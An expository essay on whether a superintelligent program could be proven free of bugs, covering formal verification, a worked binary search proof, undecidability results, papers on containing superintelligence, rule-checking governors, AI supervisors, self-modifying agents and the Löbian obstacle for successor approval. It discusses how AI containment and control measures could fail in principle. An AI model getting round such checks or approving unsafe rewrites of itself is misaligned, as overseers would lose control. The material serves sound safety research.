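# Whether a superintelligent program could be verified free of bugs

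## What a bug-free superintelligent program would be

A superintelligent program is a hypothetical program that outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. A bug is an error that makes a program behave wrongly for some input or in some circumstance. The question is whether anyone, human or machine, could produce a superintelligent program and soundly prove that it contains no bugs. Mathematical logic, which limits what anyone can prove, is relevant, and so is software engineering, where people have been proving small programs correct for about half a century.

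Most software has bugs, and people usually tolerate them. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (2025) gives a typical rate of 15 to 50 bugs per 1,000 lines of professional code. One 400,000-line NASA application, on which the agency spends about $30 million a year, has 0.01 bugs per 1,000 lines, or about four in total. Ordinary code of the same length would have between 6,000 and 20,000. When a bug surfaces, someone usually writes a patch and people keep using the software.

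There might be no time to patch a bug in a superintelligent program. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker (2016) write in *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* that a single failure of such a system may cause a catastrophe with no chance of recovery. A security team tries to reduce the number of successful attacks, but they think an AI safety team would have to reduce it to zero, which they believe nobody can do. *Safety Cases* (2024) suggests using redundancy instead. Car designers build in redundancy because a brake cable may snap, and AI developers could likewise arrange many AI systems so that several would have to misbehave together before anything terrible happened. This helps only to the extent that the failures are independent, and copies of one program share its bugs. How much one undetected error matters therefore depends on how people deploy the program as well as on how capable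 it is.

### Specifications, proofs and checkers

Nobody can say whether a program has a bug without some idea of what it should do. A specification states precisely, in a formal language, what a program must or must never do. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification for every input the specification covers.

Testing, by contrast, means running the program on a selection of inputs and checking the results. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra observed in 1969 that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. In *Getting a program right, in nine episodes*, the computer scientist Bertrand Meyer points out that even a program that multiplies two 32-bit integers has 2^64 possible inputs. At a billion tests a second, trying them all would take more than 580 years. Meyer also notes that a single failing test proves the program is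 wrong, but even a million passing tests don't prove that it will handle the next input correctly.

Testing still has defenders. Donaldson (2026), a computer scientist at Imperial College London, worked mainly on formal verification for twelve years and then moved to fuzzing, which is running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs. Fuzzing gave no guarantees, but it found real bugs in software with millions of lines of code, where proofs had been hard to scale. However, ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, argues that very capable AI systems may anticipate and exploit situations beyond human experience, which human testers would not think to include.

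Proofs can contain errors too. *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a digital signature scheme that cryptographers published in 2007 with a four-page proof of security. The proof had a mistake that nobody had noticed, and two years later other researchers showed how to break the scheme easily.

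A proof assistant, such as Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) or Isabelle, is software that mechanically checks proofs written in a formal language by people or AI systems. The mathematician Thomas Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the fundamental rules of logic. The proof checker, or kernel, accepts or rejects each proof and is small compared with the rest of the software. An error elsewhere, say in a tool that suggests proof steps, does no harm as long as the kernel rejects the bad proof that results. An error in the kernel is more serious, and is called a soundness bug if it lets the kernel accept a proof of a false statement.

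The kernel is one part of the trusted base, which is everything that must be correct for a proof to guarantee anything about the running system. The trusted base also includes the model of the hardware and any unverified compiler (the program that translates source code into machine instructions) or runtime (the software that supports a program while it runs). *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, by Lean's creator Leonardo de Moura (2026), announced a kernel called con-leche that comes with a machine-checked proof of its own consistency. This removes programming mistakes in that kernel as a source of error. But de Moura warns that the compiler and runtime used to build it may have bugs, and the consistency proof is checked by the older official kernel and assumes that set theory is consistent. The trusted base has changed and parts of it are much safer, but proofs still depend on it.

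### A worked example: binary search

Binary search finds a value in a sorted list by looking at the middle element, discarding the half that cannot contain the value, and repeating. Searching a billion elements takes about 30 steps. The program is short enough that a proof of its correctness fits on a page, but programmers have been writing versions with bugs since the 1940s.

Take a list t with positions 1 to n, sorted in ascending order, and a value x to look for. The specification is that the program must stop with Result equal to a position where x appears or, if x appears nowhere, with Result equal to 0. Here is a version from Meyer's tutorial, with the notation slightly changed:

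```
i := 1;  j := n + 1;  Result := 0
while i < j and Result = 0:
    m := (i + j) // 2            (midpoint, rounded down)
    if t[m] < x:       i := m + 1
    else if t[m] > x:  j := m
    else:              Result := m
```

Meyer arrives at this version after four attempts that look about as plausible. One loops forever on the list [0, 0], another misses the only element of a one-element list, a third reads past the end of the list, and the last returns position 3 in a two-element list.

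The proof rests on a loop invariant, a condition that holds before the loop starts and still holds after each pass. In this case it has four parts:

- 1 ≤ i ≤ j ≤ n + 1;
- every element before position i is smaller than x;
- every element from position j onwards is larger than x;
- Result is either 0 or a position where x appears.

At the start i is 1 and j is n + 1, so no elements lie before i or from j onwards, and the invariant holds trivially. Suppose it holds at the beginning of some pass. Since i < j, the midpoint m satisfies i ≤ m < j. Because the list is sorted, if t[m] is smaller than x, so is everything before it, and the program can safely move i to m + 1. If t[m] is larger than x, so is everything after it, and j can move down to m. Otherwise t[m] equals x and the program has found it, so the invariant still holds in every case.

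When the loop ends, either Result is a position where x appears, or i has met j. If i has met j, every element in the list is either smaller or larger than x, so x is not there. The loop must end because every pass either finds x or reduces the distance between i and j by at least one. This argument is mathematical induction applied to a program, and it covers lists of every length without anyone having to run the program.

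The binary search that Jon Bentley proved correct and tested in his book *Programming Pearls* still had a bug, which Joshua Bloch (2006) reported in *Extra, Extra* about two decades after the book was published. The version Bloch wrote for Java's standard library had contained the same bug for about nine years. Many programming languages store an ordinary integer in 32 bits, so the largest value is 2,147,483,647. In Java, a sum above that limit wraps round to a negative number, which makes the search fail. The bug can appear only in lists of roughly a billion elements or more, which nobody had in the 1980s.

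A May 2004 bug report in the records of the Java project OpenJDK (2004) describes the failure and notes that it "can be reproduced rarely." The user searched a list of 1.1 billion elements for a value in the last place, and the program crashed trying to read position −1,064,671,149. The arithmetic can be reconstructed. Java numbers positions from 0, and after five passes the remaining range runs from 1,065,625,000 to 1,099,999,999. Their sum is 2,165,624,999, which is over the limit and wraps round to −2,129,342,297. Half of that, rounded down, is the position in the error message.

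The proof fails at the step i ≤ m < j, which holds for mathematical integers but not for 32-bit integers. Bentley's reasoning was valid for a machine with unbounded integers, and he had partly anticipated the problem. In his original 1983 column, quoted by Meyer, he called the proof "still unfinished by some standards" and asked how one would rule out word overflow.

The usual repair is to compute the midpoint as i + (j − i) // 2, which never exceeds j. Bloch's first fix for C had to be corrected in 2008, after a reader noticed that the C standard leaves the result of such an overflow undefined. Even with the safe midpoint, if n is 2,147,483,647, then n + 1 overflows in the first line of the program above, the loop never runs, and the program reports that x is absent. A careful verifier would rewrite that line or require in the specification that n be smaller.

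Bloch concluded that one must test a program even after proving it correct. Meyer draws a somewhat different but compatible lesson, that a proof should cover the program as it runs on a real computer. A verification tool that models 32-bit integers would reject the faulty midpoint line because i ≤ m no longer follows, but someone must first include those integers in the model.

### Three meanings of "bug-free"

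Someone who asks for a bug-free program may want it to meet its specification, do what its makers intended, or never fail in use.

A proof can show that a program meets its specification, assuming the trusted base is correct. Bentley's proof did this for a program on an idealized machine, and a more detailed proof can do it for one written in a real programming language.

Verifying that a program does what its makers intended is harder than verifying that it meets its specification, because an intention is not a formal object. Suppose x appears five times in the list. The specification allows any of the five positions, so a programmer who wanted the earliest one may get the wrong answer from a fully verified program. The specification also sets no speed requirement, so a program that searches the list from one end to the other satisfies it too. Both gaps are easy to close once somebody notices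 them (Meyer shows how to extend the proof to a bound on the number of steps), but people have to notice them, and there may be far more to notice when a program can act in the whole world.

Never failing in use is an even stronger requirement. The verified search may receive an unsorted list, which the theorem does not cover, or a memory chip may corrupt a value while the search is running. MIRI gives an example from cryptography, where attackers have sometimes broken encryption by analyzing the power a computer draws and the radiation it emits while encrypting a message. Security proofs usually leave these out. A verifier can respond by modelling more, starting with the hardware. To prove anything about real-world harm, the verifier needs a world model, a formal description of how a program's actions affect its surroundings. ARIA expects that people will eventually be able to build world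 models that cover the physical and social conditions human flourishing depends on. Even then, the theorem would be about the model, and whether the model matches the world would be an empirical question.

MIRI held that no system can be "provably safe" in the strongest sense, because either the specification or the proof might be wrong. It still supported using proofs because it thought they offer more precision than any other method. It summarized its view as "If we prove it correct, it might work", and it expected certain failure without a proof.

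### Forms of program and kinds of verifier

Binary search is a few lines of readable code. A superintelligent program might also be readable code, only vastly more of it, and then verifying it would be the same kind of work on a larger scale.

The program might instead be a trained neural network, whose behaviour depends on billions of numerical weights set by training rather than written by a programmer. Verifying the software that runs the network is separate from verifying the function its weights define. Donaldson and his collaborators have begun a project called Keystone to verify inference software, the code that runs a trained language model for its users. This code has an unusually clean specification, because the model's next output is a well-defined mathematical function of the weights and the preceding text. A proof that the software computes this function faithfully would be worth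 having. It would leave open whether the function is a good one, since verified software would also correctly compute any harmful plans the weights produced.

A program could also combine code and neural networks. MIRI suggested that early general AI might have layers, with only the top control layer built to allow proofs of correctness, and did not assume that anyone would need to verify the entire system. How much those proofs would show about the whole system depends on whether the top layer can constrain the ones beneath it.

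If a system rewrites itself, a proof about one version may not cover the next. In 2005, MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky hoped that such a system could prove each rewrite correct. The idea appealed to him partly because a proof in a consistent logical system does not become less reliable as it gets longer, whereas a machine with more parts has more ways to fail. This reliability applies only to the deduction, so a mistaken specification would still pass from one version to the next.

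*Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* (2016) lists several possible verifiers: people, software, hybrids of the two, superintelligent systems, and oracles, which are imaginary verifiers free of the limits on what any algorithm can decide. The practical options have changed considerably in the past two years. According to Hales, the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, a theorem about packing spheres, took people about 20 work-years and came to about 500,000 lines. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that AI had written in 11 days.

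If the kernel is sound, nobody has to read all 13 million lines. Donaldson explains that a language model that proposes proofs doesn't need to be trusted, since its mistakes can at worst waste time and computing power. People still have to read the theorem statement and the definitions behind it, because a proof checker cannot check whether those are the right ones. The same division of labour could in principle apply to a superintelligent program that writes a proof about its own code, as long as the checker is separate from the program and beyond its control. If the program's own judgement is the only check, a single flaw in its reasoning could both cause a bug and lead it to conclude that there is none.

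## What undecidability theorems rule out

A proof checker can check a proof that somebody else has found, but no tool can work out for itself, for every program and specification, whether the program meets the specification. Mathematicians have known this since the 1950s, and several authors have concluded from it that nobody could verify a superintelligent program. But the theorems are about tools that must judge every possible program, and most of the disagreement is over what they imply about a single one.

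### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that the halting problem is undecidable: no single algorithm can take any program and any input and always say correctly whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose someone had such an algorithm, called halts. They could use it to write this program:

```
contrary(p):
    if halts(p, p):  loop forever
    else:            stop
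```

When contrary is given its own text as input, it loops forever if halts predicts that it will stop, and it stops if halts predicts that it will loop forever. The prediction is wrong either way, so the algorithm cannot exist.

Henry Gordon Rice extended this result to almost every question about what programs do. A property is semantic if it depends only on a program's behaviour, not on how the code is written, and non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. By Rice's theorem, every non-trivial semantic property is undecidable. Being a correct binary search is such a property, and the proof for this case goes as follows.

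1. Suppose an algorithm D can decide whether any given program is a correct binary search.
2. Take any program a and input i, and ask whether a halts on i.
3. Write a new program t. Given a list and a value, t first runs a on i and throws away the result. It then runs a verified binary search on the list and the value.
4. If a halts on i, t always reaches the search and returns the right answer, so t is a correct binary search. If a never halts on i, t never returns anything, so it is not.
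5. D's verdict on t therefore reveals whether a halts on i. D only has to read t, so it doesn't matter that t might run forever. But no algorithm solves the halting problem, so D cannot exist.

The same steps work for any other property that a program lacks if it never returns anything. If such a program has the property, as with "never outputs a harmful command", the argument can be applied to the opposite property.

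The theorem shows that every proposed algorithm fails on some program, which may be a different program for each algorithm. A yes-or-no question about one fixed program cannot be undecidable, because one of two trivial algorithms (always print "yes" or always print "no") answers it correctly. Verifying a single program depends on whether anyone can find a proof, and the proof for binary search fits on a page.

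Rice's theorem also assumes that the tool must always answer. A tool that may return "unknown" can be right every time it does answer, though it will fail to recognize some correct programs. Type checkers, which many programming languages use to rule out certain errors before a program runs, work this way. They reject some programs that would have run without those errors, and programmers rewrite the code until the checker accepts it. Designers can also choose to write a program that they know how to verify. For example, if an engineer found that a binary search began with an unrelated calculation that might never end, they would delete the calculation.

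### Whether a superintelligence can be contained

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applies the same reduction to harm. It considers a function that decides whether a program R, running on an input D, will harm humans, and a controller that lets R run if and only if it won't. A Turing machine is an idealized computer that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape, following a fixed table of instructions. The paper constructs a program that runs an arbitrary Turing machine and then calls a routine named HarmHumans(). This program harms humans exactly when the Turing machine halts. The harm-deciding function would therefore solve the halting problem, so it cannot exist.

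The argument so far is a special case of Rice's theorem, applied to one particular property. To get from arbitrary programs to a superintelligent one, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent program can simulate any Turing machine, takes the state of the world as its input, and has at least one harmful action available. They conclude that total containment is impossible in principle.

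A month later, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge objected in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) that engineers are interested in particular programs rather than arbitrary ones. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. As for the added assumption, CSER suggests that engineers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary subroutines. It adds that such an AI might still be unpredictable in practice, because complex programs have unintended consequences.

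CSER is right about particular programs, and the added assumption is too weak to rule out verification even if the AI runs arbitrary subroutines. A web browser runs whatever scripts a page supplies, and no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary script will halt. The browser's makers could still prove that no script can delete the user's files, because that depends on the code that handles deletion requests, which stays the same whatever the script computes. The undecidability of halting extends to harmful actions only if those actions can depend on the outcome of an arbitrary computation, and a designer may be able to prevent that.

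The theorem also depends on defining the controller as a program that blocks every harmful run and allows every harmless one. It doesn't rule out a controller that may block some harmless runs or, at the extreme, block everything. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that they have excluded only a single algorithm that handles every case. They say that approximate methods would at best leave "an arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate". But it would be consistent with the theorem for all of those errors to be harmless runs that the controller blocks, rather than harmful runs that it allows. The AI would then be less useful.

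Alfonseca and colleagues also argue that formal verification works only for highly restricted programs and inputs, whereas a superintelligence would be written in a general-purpose language and take the whole world as input. Binary search is a counterexample to part of this, because people write it in general-purpose languages and its correctness proof covers lists of every length. The harder problems are the size of a superintelligent program and the lack of a formal definition of harm, and computability theory has little bearing on either.

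CSER's reply has weaknesses too. AI agents now routinely write and run code, so an AI that could not do so would be much less useful. A milder rule would give every subroutine a time limit, which guarantees that it stops but not that it does no harm before then. CSER also claims that writing a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle takes deliberate effort, but research on very small Turing machines suggests that programs can at least be extremely hard to predict without anyone intending it.

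That research concerns busy beavers, the halting machines that run longest or write the most symbols for a given number of states. (A state is roughly one line in the machine's instruction table.) Alfonseca and colleagues used busy beavers to illustrate how hard containment would be. In 2021 nobody had proved which five-state machine was the busy beaver, and about 40 machines remained unresolved. In July 2024, bbchallenge's *BB(5) = 47,176,870* announced that an online collaboration had settled the question. *Coq proof of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Stérin and The bbchallenge Collaboration, 2025) describes how the collaboration enumerated 181,385,789 five-state machines and decided whether each one halts. No general method can decide whether any given machine halts, but the collaboration didn't need one for a finite list of particular machines.

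Six-state machines are much harder. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*, researchers discovered one called Antihydra in June 2024. Determining whether it halts means solving a problem like the Collatz conjecture, a famously difficult question about repeatedly halving a number if it is even, or tripling it and adding one if it is odd. BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026) credits AI solvers with much of a rise in solved six-state machines in September 2026. BusyBeaverWiki also reports that on 3 November a contributor used Rocq to confirm proofs for 22 machines with two states and five symbols, which people had solved with AI assistance. That left 37 machines in that class without a formal proof. People and AI systems keep settling individual cases, but even a tiny program can remain unsolved for years.

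### Checking an agent against rules

Explicit rules about actions are less vague than a ban on harm, but Jilk (2016), in *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior*, proves that no general procedure can verify compliance with them either. He models an agent as a program that alternately receives an input and chooses an action, producing a history of inputs and actions. The rules are a set of acceptable histories. They must forbid something and always leave the agent at least one acceptable action. An agent passes if, after every acceptable history, it chooses an action that keeps the history acceptable. Some agents pass and others don't, so by Rice's theorem no algorithm can correctly decide for every agent whether it passes.

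Jilk says this does not rule out a manual proof about a particular agent. His example is an agent that never outputs any action, which is easy to verify. For more capable agents, he worries about the amount of work. The developers would need a new proof after every change to the code, and for an agent that learns, the proof would have to cover everything it might learn from every possible history. When Jilk wrote this, people would have had to do most of that work by hand. If AI systems can write the proofs with little effort, repeating them will be much less of an obstacle, although each change will still require finding a new proof.

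Jilk also describes a way to avoid proving anything about the agent's internal reasoning. A separate program, which he calls a deontological governor, would check each proposed action against the rules and replace any that broke them. The governor could be much simpler than the agent and would not need a new proof every time the agent learned something. However, an algorithm must be able to apply the rules. If the agent can build a successor, and the rules allow only successors that will always obey the same rules, the governor has to decide whether an arbitrary program will always obey them, which is undecidable. Jilk suggests requiring every successor to use the same governor, but this limits what the successors can be. The governor also checks actions and not their consequences, so people would still need to know which actions are dangerous.

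### Accurate, trusted and as capable as people

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, prove that an AI system cannot be safe, trusted and an artificial general intelligence at the same time. The result sounds fatal to verified superintelligence, but it depends heavily on three definitions:

- A system is safe if it never makes a false claim. It may always answer "don't know".
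- A system is trusted if people assume that it is safe, whether because of a proof, tests or anything else.
- A system is an artificial general intelligence if, whenever a human has a provably correct solution to some instance of a task, the system has at least some chance of solving that instance too.

The 2026 version, *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, calls the first property accuracy and the last human-level reasoning. These names are clearer, since a system that never makes a false claim might still do great harm.

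Their main example is deciding whether a program is well-behaved, meaning that it stops on every input. Let A be the AI system, and assume for now that A itself always stops and gives the same answer each time. Consider this program:

```
goedel_program:
    if A(goedel_program) = "well-behaved":  loop forever
    else:                                   return 0
```

If A answered "well-behaved", the program would loop forever and the answer would be false. An accurate A therefore never gives that answer, so the program always returns 0 and is well-behaved. Anyone who trusts A can use this reasoning to prove that the program stops, but A can never give the correct answer. Panigrahy and Sharan remove the two simplifying assumptions, that A always halts and that it doesn't answer at random, by giving the program a written record of a possible run of A to check. The record is finite, so checking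 it always takes finite time.

The theorem extends to other properties, including whether a program ever enters a harmful state. Even if the probabilities it gives need only be within 0.25 of the true ones, an algorithm A that always stops must abstain every time on some program that halts with probability at least 0.99.

Humans have an advantage in the proof because they assume that A is accurate, and A cannot safely use that assumption in the same way. Panigrahy and Sharan point out that if engineers give A the missing answer, they create a new system with its own troublesome program. But people have the same problem. Suppose a program waits a day for Alice's verdict, loops forever if she writes "this program halts", and stops otherwise. If Alice never makes false claims, she cannot certify that it halts, but a colleague who trusts her can prove it. Alice would therefore fall short of human-level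 reasoning as the paper defines it, and so would any other individual person.

Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that the theorem concerns the worst case and that an accurate, trusted system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. A superintelligent program could fail on programs like this one, because it doesn't have to beat people at every task to be superintelligent. The theorem also doesn't rule out a proof that the system is accurate. If people found such a proof, the theorem implies that they could answer some questions about programs that the system could not.

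### Systems that change themselves or supervise each other

A program might pass verification and then rewrite itself. Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that the same obstacle arises in verifying a fixed system, a self-modifying one, or one supervised by another AI. He calls it the Expressivity Invariant: no algorithm can certify the safety of a system that can run any program and modify itself without limit, or the safety of an adequate verifier of that system.

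For fixed systems he relies on Rice's theorem, though he accepts that people can in principle check a single fixed, finite system by exhaustive search. For self-modifying systems he considers a rule that turns each program into its next version. He assumes that the rule treats programs alike if they behave alike, that it turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one, and that a program that never outputs anything is unsafe and stays unsafe under the rule. He then uses Rice's theorem to prove that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the rule will leave that program's safety status unchanged.

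That much is correct. But Gumbau Mezquita also claims that, for any sequence of versions, an algorithm can certify lasting safety only if the system eventually stops changing its behaviour. This doesn't follow, because the lack of a general method doesn't show that a particular program can't be certified.

A small counterexample shows why. In it, a program is safe if it returns an answer for every whole number from 0 up and the answer is always larger than the input. The rewriting rule compares the program's answers for 0 and 1. If the second answer is exactly one more than the first, the next version adds 1 to all the answers. Otherwise the next version always returns 0. This rule turns the safe program that computes 2n + 1 into an unsafe one, and it meets the theorem's other conditions too. But if the first program computes n + 1, its successors compute n + 2, n + 3 and so on. The behaviour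 never stops changing, yet every version is safe. A one-line induction proves this, and a proof checker could easily verify the proof in advance.

A real self-improving AI would be far more complicated, and finding such a proof might be extremely hard. But the difficulty would come from that particular system, and its designers could reduce it by restricting which rewrites they allow. Gumbau Mezquita discusses this option and objects that it sacrifices some capacity for self-improvement. That objection is reasonable, but it does not show that verification is impossible.

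His argument about supervision has the same gap. He imagines a chain of AIs, each supervising the one before it, and applies his theorem to each supervisor. The theorem shows only that no algorithm can judge every possible supervisor, so engineers may still be able to verify the one they built. He also assumes that a supervisor must be as general as the system it checks, because a weaker one could examine only a limited sample of behaviour. This is true of testing, but a simple proof checker can check a proof about the program. Someone must still verify the checker, but it doesn't have to be another superintelligence.

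Gumbau Mezquita's results establish that nobody can build one automatic procedure that approves exactly the safe rewrites of all possible programs. He writes that his theorem does not imply that self-modifying systems are unsafe, and that no universal theorem can determine in advance whether a particular system will go wrong.

### A program that set theory cannot settle

The impossibility results so far concern general methods. Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, from 1931, yields particular statements that a chosen set of axioms cannot prove, though other axioms may. It states that any consistent set of axioms that an algorithm can list and that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic leaves some statements neither provable nor refutable.

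A version of the theorem for programs follows from the halting problem. Suppose some axioms never prove a false statement about whether a program halts and can settle the question for every program. Then an algorithm could determine whether any given program halts by searching through all possible proofs until it found one that the program halts or one that it doesn't. This would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. So for any axioms that never prove a false statement about halting, there is a program that runs forever but that the axioms cannot prove runs forever.

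Researchers have built such programs for ZFC, the axioms of set theory that underlie almost all of mathematics. One searches through every possible proof from the axioms and halts if it finds a proof that 0 = 1. If ZFC is consistent, the search never ends, but ZFC cannot prove that it never ends, because that would prove ZFC's own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out.

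These programs can be small. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* records that in 2016 Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson built the first explicit Turing machine whose behaviour ZFC cannot settle, with 7,910 states. Their machine tested a different statement, and the claim that ZFC cannot settle it relies on a result with no published proof. By August 2025 Andrew Wade had a 432-state machine that searches directly for a contradiction. The record was broken four times in October 2026, twice with help from ChatGPT. The smallest known machine has 215 states. Vladimir Reshetnikov announced it on 21 October, along with a Rocq formalization he produced with Claude. The machine's tape uses two symbols, so the program is a table of 430 entries. The five-state proof means the minimum is at least six states, and Aaronson has conjectured that it is 20 or fewer.

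A superintelligent program would certainly have more than 215 states, so it would not be small enough to guarantee that ZFC can settle every question about it. But programs whose behaviour ZFC cannot settle may be rare among useful ones. The designers of the 215-state machine tied its behaviour to the consistency of set theory, which most programmers have no reason to do. Anyone willing to add the axiom "ZFC is consistent" can immediately prove that the machine runs forever. However, there are other programs whose behaviour the stronger axioms cannot settle, and people have to decide whether they believe the new axiom.

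A verifier may face very difficult questions long before it runs into incompleteness. In *The 8000th Busy Beaver number eludes ZF set theory*, Aaronson describes a 4,888-state machine that halts if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is false. Verifying that the machine runs forever would require proving the conjecture, which says that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. A superintelligent program might often start such searches while working on mathematics. Its designers wouldn't need to know how each search would turn out if they could prove that the program stops searching after a set time and honestly reports that it found nothing.

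### Finite computers

Undecidability in the strict sense does not apply to real computers, because their memory is finite. A computer with n bits of memory can be in at most 2^n states. If it runs a deterministic program without outside input, then within 2^n steps it must either halt or return to an earlier state, after which it repeats the same cycle forever. An observer with a large enough counter could therefore determine whether any such program halts. With outside input, each step may have several possible next states, but the observer could still in principle explore every reachable state.

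In practice the number of states grows much too fast, a problem engineers call state explosion. Just 34 bytes of memory allow more states than there are atoms in the observable universe, by the usual estimate of 10^80. For a laptop with 16 gigabytes, the number of states has about 41 billion digits. Even a superintelligence couldn't check that many states one at a time.

Panigrahy and Sharan show that even a clever algorithm sometimes has to run for almost as long as the time limit it is asked about. For any time limit T, they construct a program that refers to the system judging it and has a short proof that it will not halt within T steps. If the system is accurate, it must answer "don't know" unless it runs for almost T steps itself. People who trust the system can prove the answer quickly.

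Gumbau Mezquita makes a broader argument about finite machines in reply to Melo and colleagues, who proposed in 2025 that AI restricted to programs guaranteed to halt would escape undecidability. He cites Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem, which implies that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary logical statement holds in every finite structure. Whether a guarantee holds for all possible finite hardware would therefore be undecidable in general. He argues that even for one fixed system, the hardest cases would take an infeasible amount of computation. He compares this to chess, a finite game that has a correct answer for every position but roughly 10^44 positions.

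These are again results about the worst case. A developer needs a guarantee for the hardware the program will run on, and a particular statement about all finite machines may still have a short proof. A finite program can also be verified by proof instead of exhaustive search. A sorted list of a billion 32-bit integers takes up 32 billion bits, so nobody could test binary search on every such list, but a one-page proof shows that it works on all of them.

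## Whether a system can prove itself or its successor correct

A program that improves itself would need a new proof for every new version. If the new version is ordinary code, like binary search, the program can prove things about it in the usual way. But it might also build a successor that makes its own decisions by finding proofs. It would then have to rely on proofs that nobody has written yet, and two theorems of mathematical logic limit how far it can justify relying on them.

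The program can't avoid the problem by predicting everything the successor will do, because a program that could do that would already be as smart as the successor. MIRI calls this the Vingean principle, after the writer Vernor Vinge, and uses the term Vingean reflection for the abstract reasoning about smarter agents that has to replace prediction. In MIRI's example, existing verification methods could ensure that a "smart" drone obeys certain rules of engagement, but an artificial general running an entire war would invent strategies that nobody expected, and verifying its behaviour would be a different problem.

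### Gödel's second theorem and Löb's theorem

Let T be a theory, meaning a set of axioms and everything that follows from them. Assume, as in Gödel's first theorem, that an algorithm can list the axioms and that they are strong enough for arithmetic. T ⊢ φ means that T proves the statement φ. Since proofs are finite texts and numbers can encode texts, T can express statements about its own proofs. □φ is the arithmetical statement that T proves φ. If ⊥ is a contradiction such as 0 = 1, then ¬□⊥ means that T is consistent.

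Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states that a consistent theory cannot prove its own consistency if its axioms can be listed by an algorithm and it includes enough arithmetic. Such a proof would be no reason to trust the theory anyway, because an inconsistent theory proves everything, including its own consistency. A stronger theory can often prove the first one consistent. The con-leche kernel's proof of its own consistency does not contradict the theorem, because it relies on an assumption about set theory.

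Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955, is more general:

If T ⊢ □φ → φ, then T ⊢ φ.

In words, T can prove "if φ is provable, then φ is true" only if it can prove φ. For example, anyone who trusts T will agree that if T proves 2 + 2 = 5, then 2 + 2 = 5, because they are sure that T doesn't prove 2 + 2 = 5. But if T itself proved that conditional, it would also prove 2 + 2 = 5. Gödel's theorem is the case where φ is ⊥, because □⊥ → ⊥ is equivalent to ¬□⊥.

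The proof uses three facts about provability:

- (a) If T ⊢ φ, then T ⊢ □φ.
- (b) T ⊢ □(φ → χ) → (□φ → □χ).
- (c) T ⊢ □φ → □□φ.

It also uses the diagonal lemma, a standard result, to obtain a sentence ψ such that T ⊢ ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ). In effect, ψ means "if this sentence is provable, then φ". The argument goes as follows.

1. By the choice of ψ, T proves ψ → (□ψ → φ).
2. Applying (a) once and (b) twice, T proves □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ).
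3. By (c), T proves □ψ → □□ψ. Together with step 2, this gives □ψ → □φ.
4. Now suppose that T proves □φ → φ. Then T proves □ψ → φ.
5. But □ψ → φ is equivalent to ψ, so T proves ψ.
6. By (a), T proves □ψ, and by step 4 it proves φ.

### The Löbian obstacle

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) applies these theorems to AI that builds new versions of itself. A tiling agent approves the construction of agents very similar to itself, so that the pattern repeats. The most straightforward design for such an agent fails because of what researchers call the Löbian obstacle.

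*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) shows the obstacle in a simple design. The agent has a default action, such as doing nothing, and a clever but untrusted component called the suggester. The suggester may propose another action, with a formal proof in T that the action's expected utility (the average value of its outcomes, weighted by probability) is at least as high as the default's. The agent checks the proof, then takes the proposed action if the proof is valid and the default action otherwise. Anyone who believes T's theorems can conclude that the agent does at least as well as the default, however unreliable the suggester is.

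Suppose the suggester now proposes replacing the agent with a successor of the same design. Let φ(a) mean "action a is at least as good as the successor's default". By reading the successor's code, the agent can prove that the successor will depart from its default only after finding a valid proof of φ(a) in T. The agent therefore knows that T proves φ(a), written □φ(a), and must infer φ(a) from this. Since it doesn't know which action the successor will choose, it needs □φ(a) → φ(a) for every action a. By Löb's theorem, T can prove this only if it already proves φ(a) for every action, which would mean that no action is worse than the default. So the agent cannot use this argument to approve even an exact copy of itself.

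Adding the missing step as an axiom, so that the theory includes the claim that its own theorems are true, makes the theory inconsistent by Gödel's theorem. An agent using it could then prove that any action is a good one. Fallenstein and Soares illustrate the danger with the procrastination paradox. An agent's goal is to have a button pressed, no matter when. It reasons that if it waits, then at the next moment it will either press the button or have proved that the button will be pressed later, so it waits. The same reasoning works at every later moment, so the agent never presses the button. An agent that uses plain ZFC cannot complete the argument, so it presses the button immediately. Any solution to the Löbian obstacle has to let an agent approve good rewrites without making this argument possible.

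### A chain of three generations

The simplest solution from the 2013 paper gives each agent a slightly stronger theory than its successor has. Let T0 be ZFC. T1 is T0 plus axioms stating, for each formula φ and every number n, that if T0 proves φ(n), then φ(n) is true. T2 extends T1 in the same way.

| Agent | Theory | Successor it can approve |
|---|---|---|
| A2 | T2, which includes "what T1 proves is true" | A1 |
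| A1 | T1, which includes "what T0 proves is true" | A0 |
| A0 | T0, which is ZFC | none by this argument |

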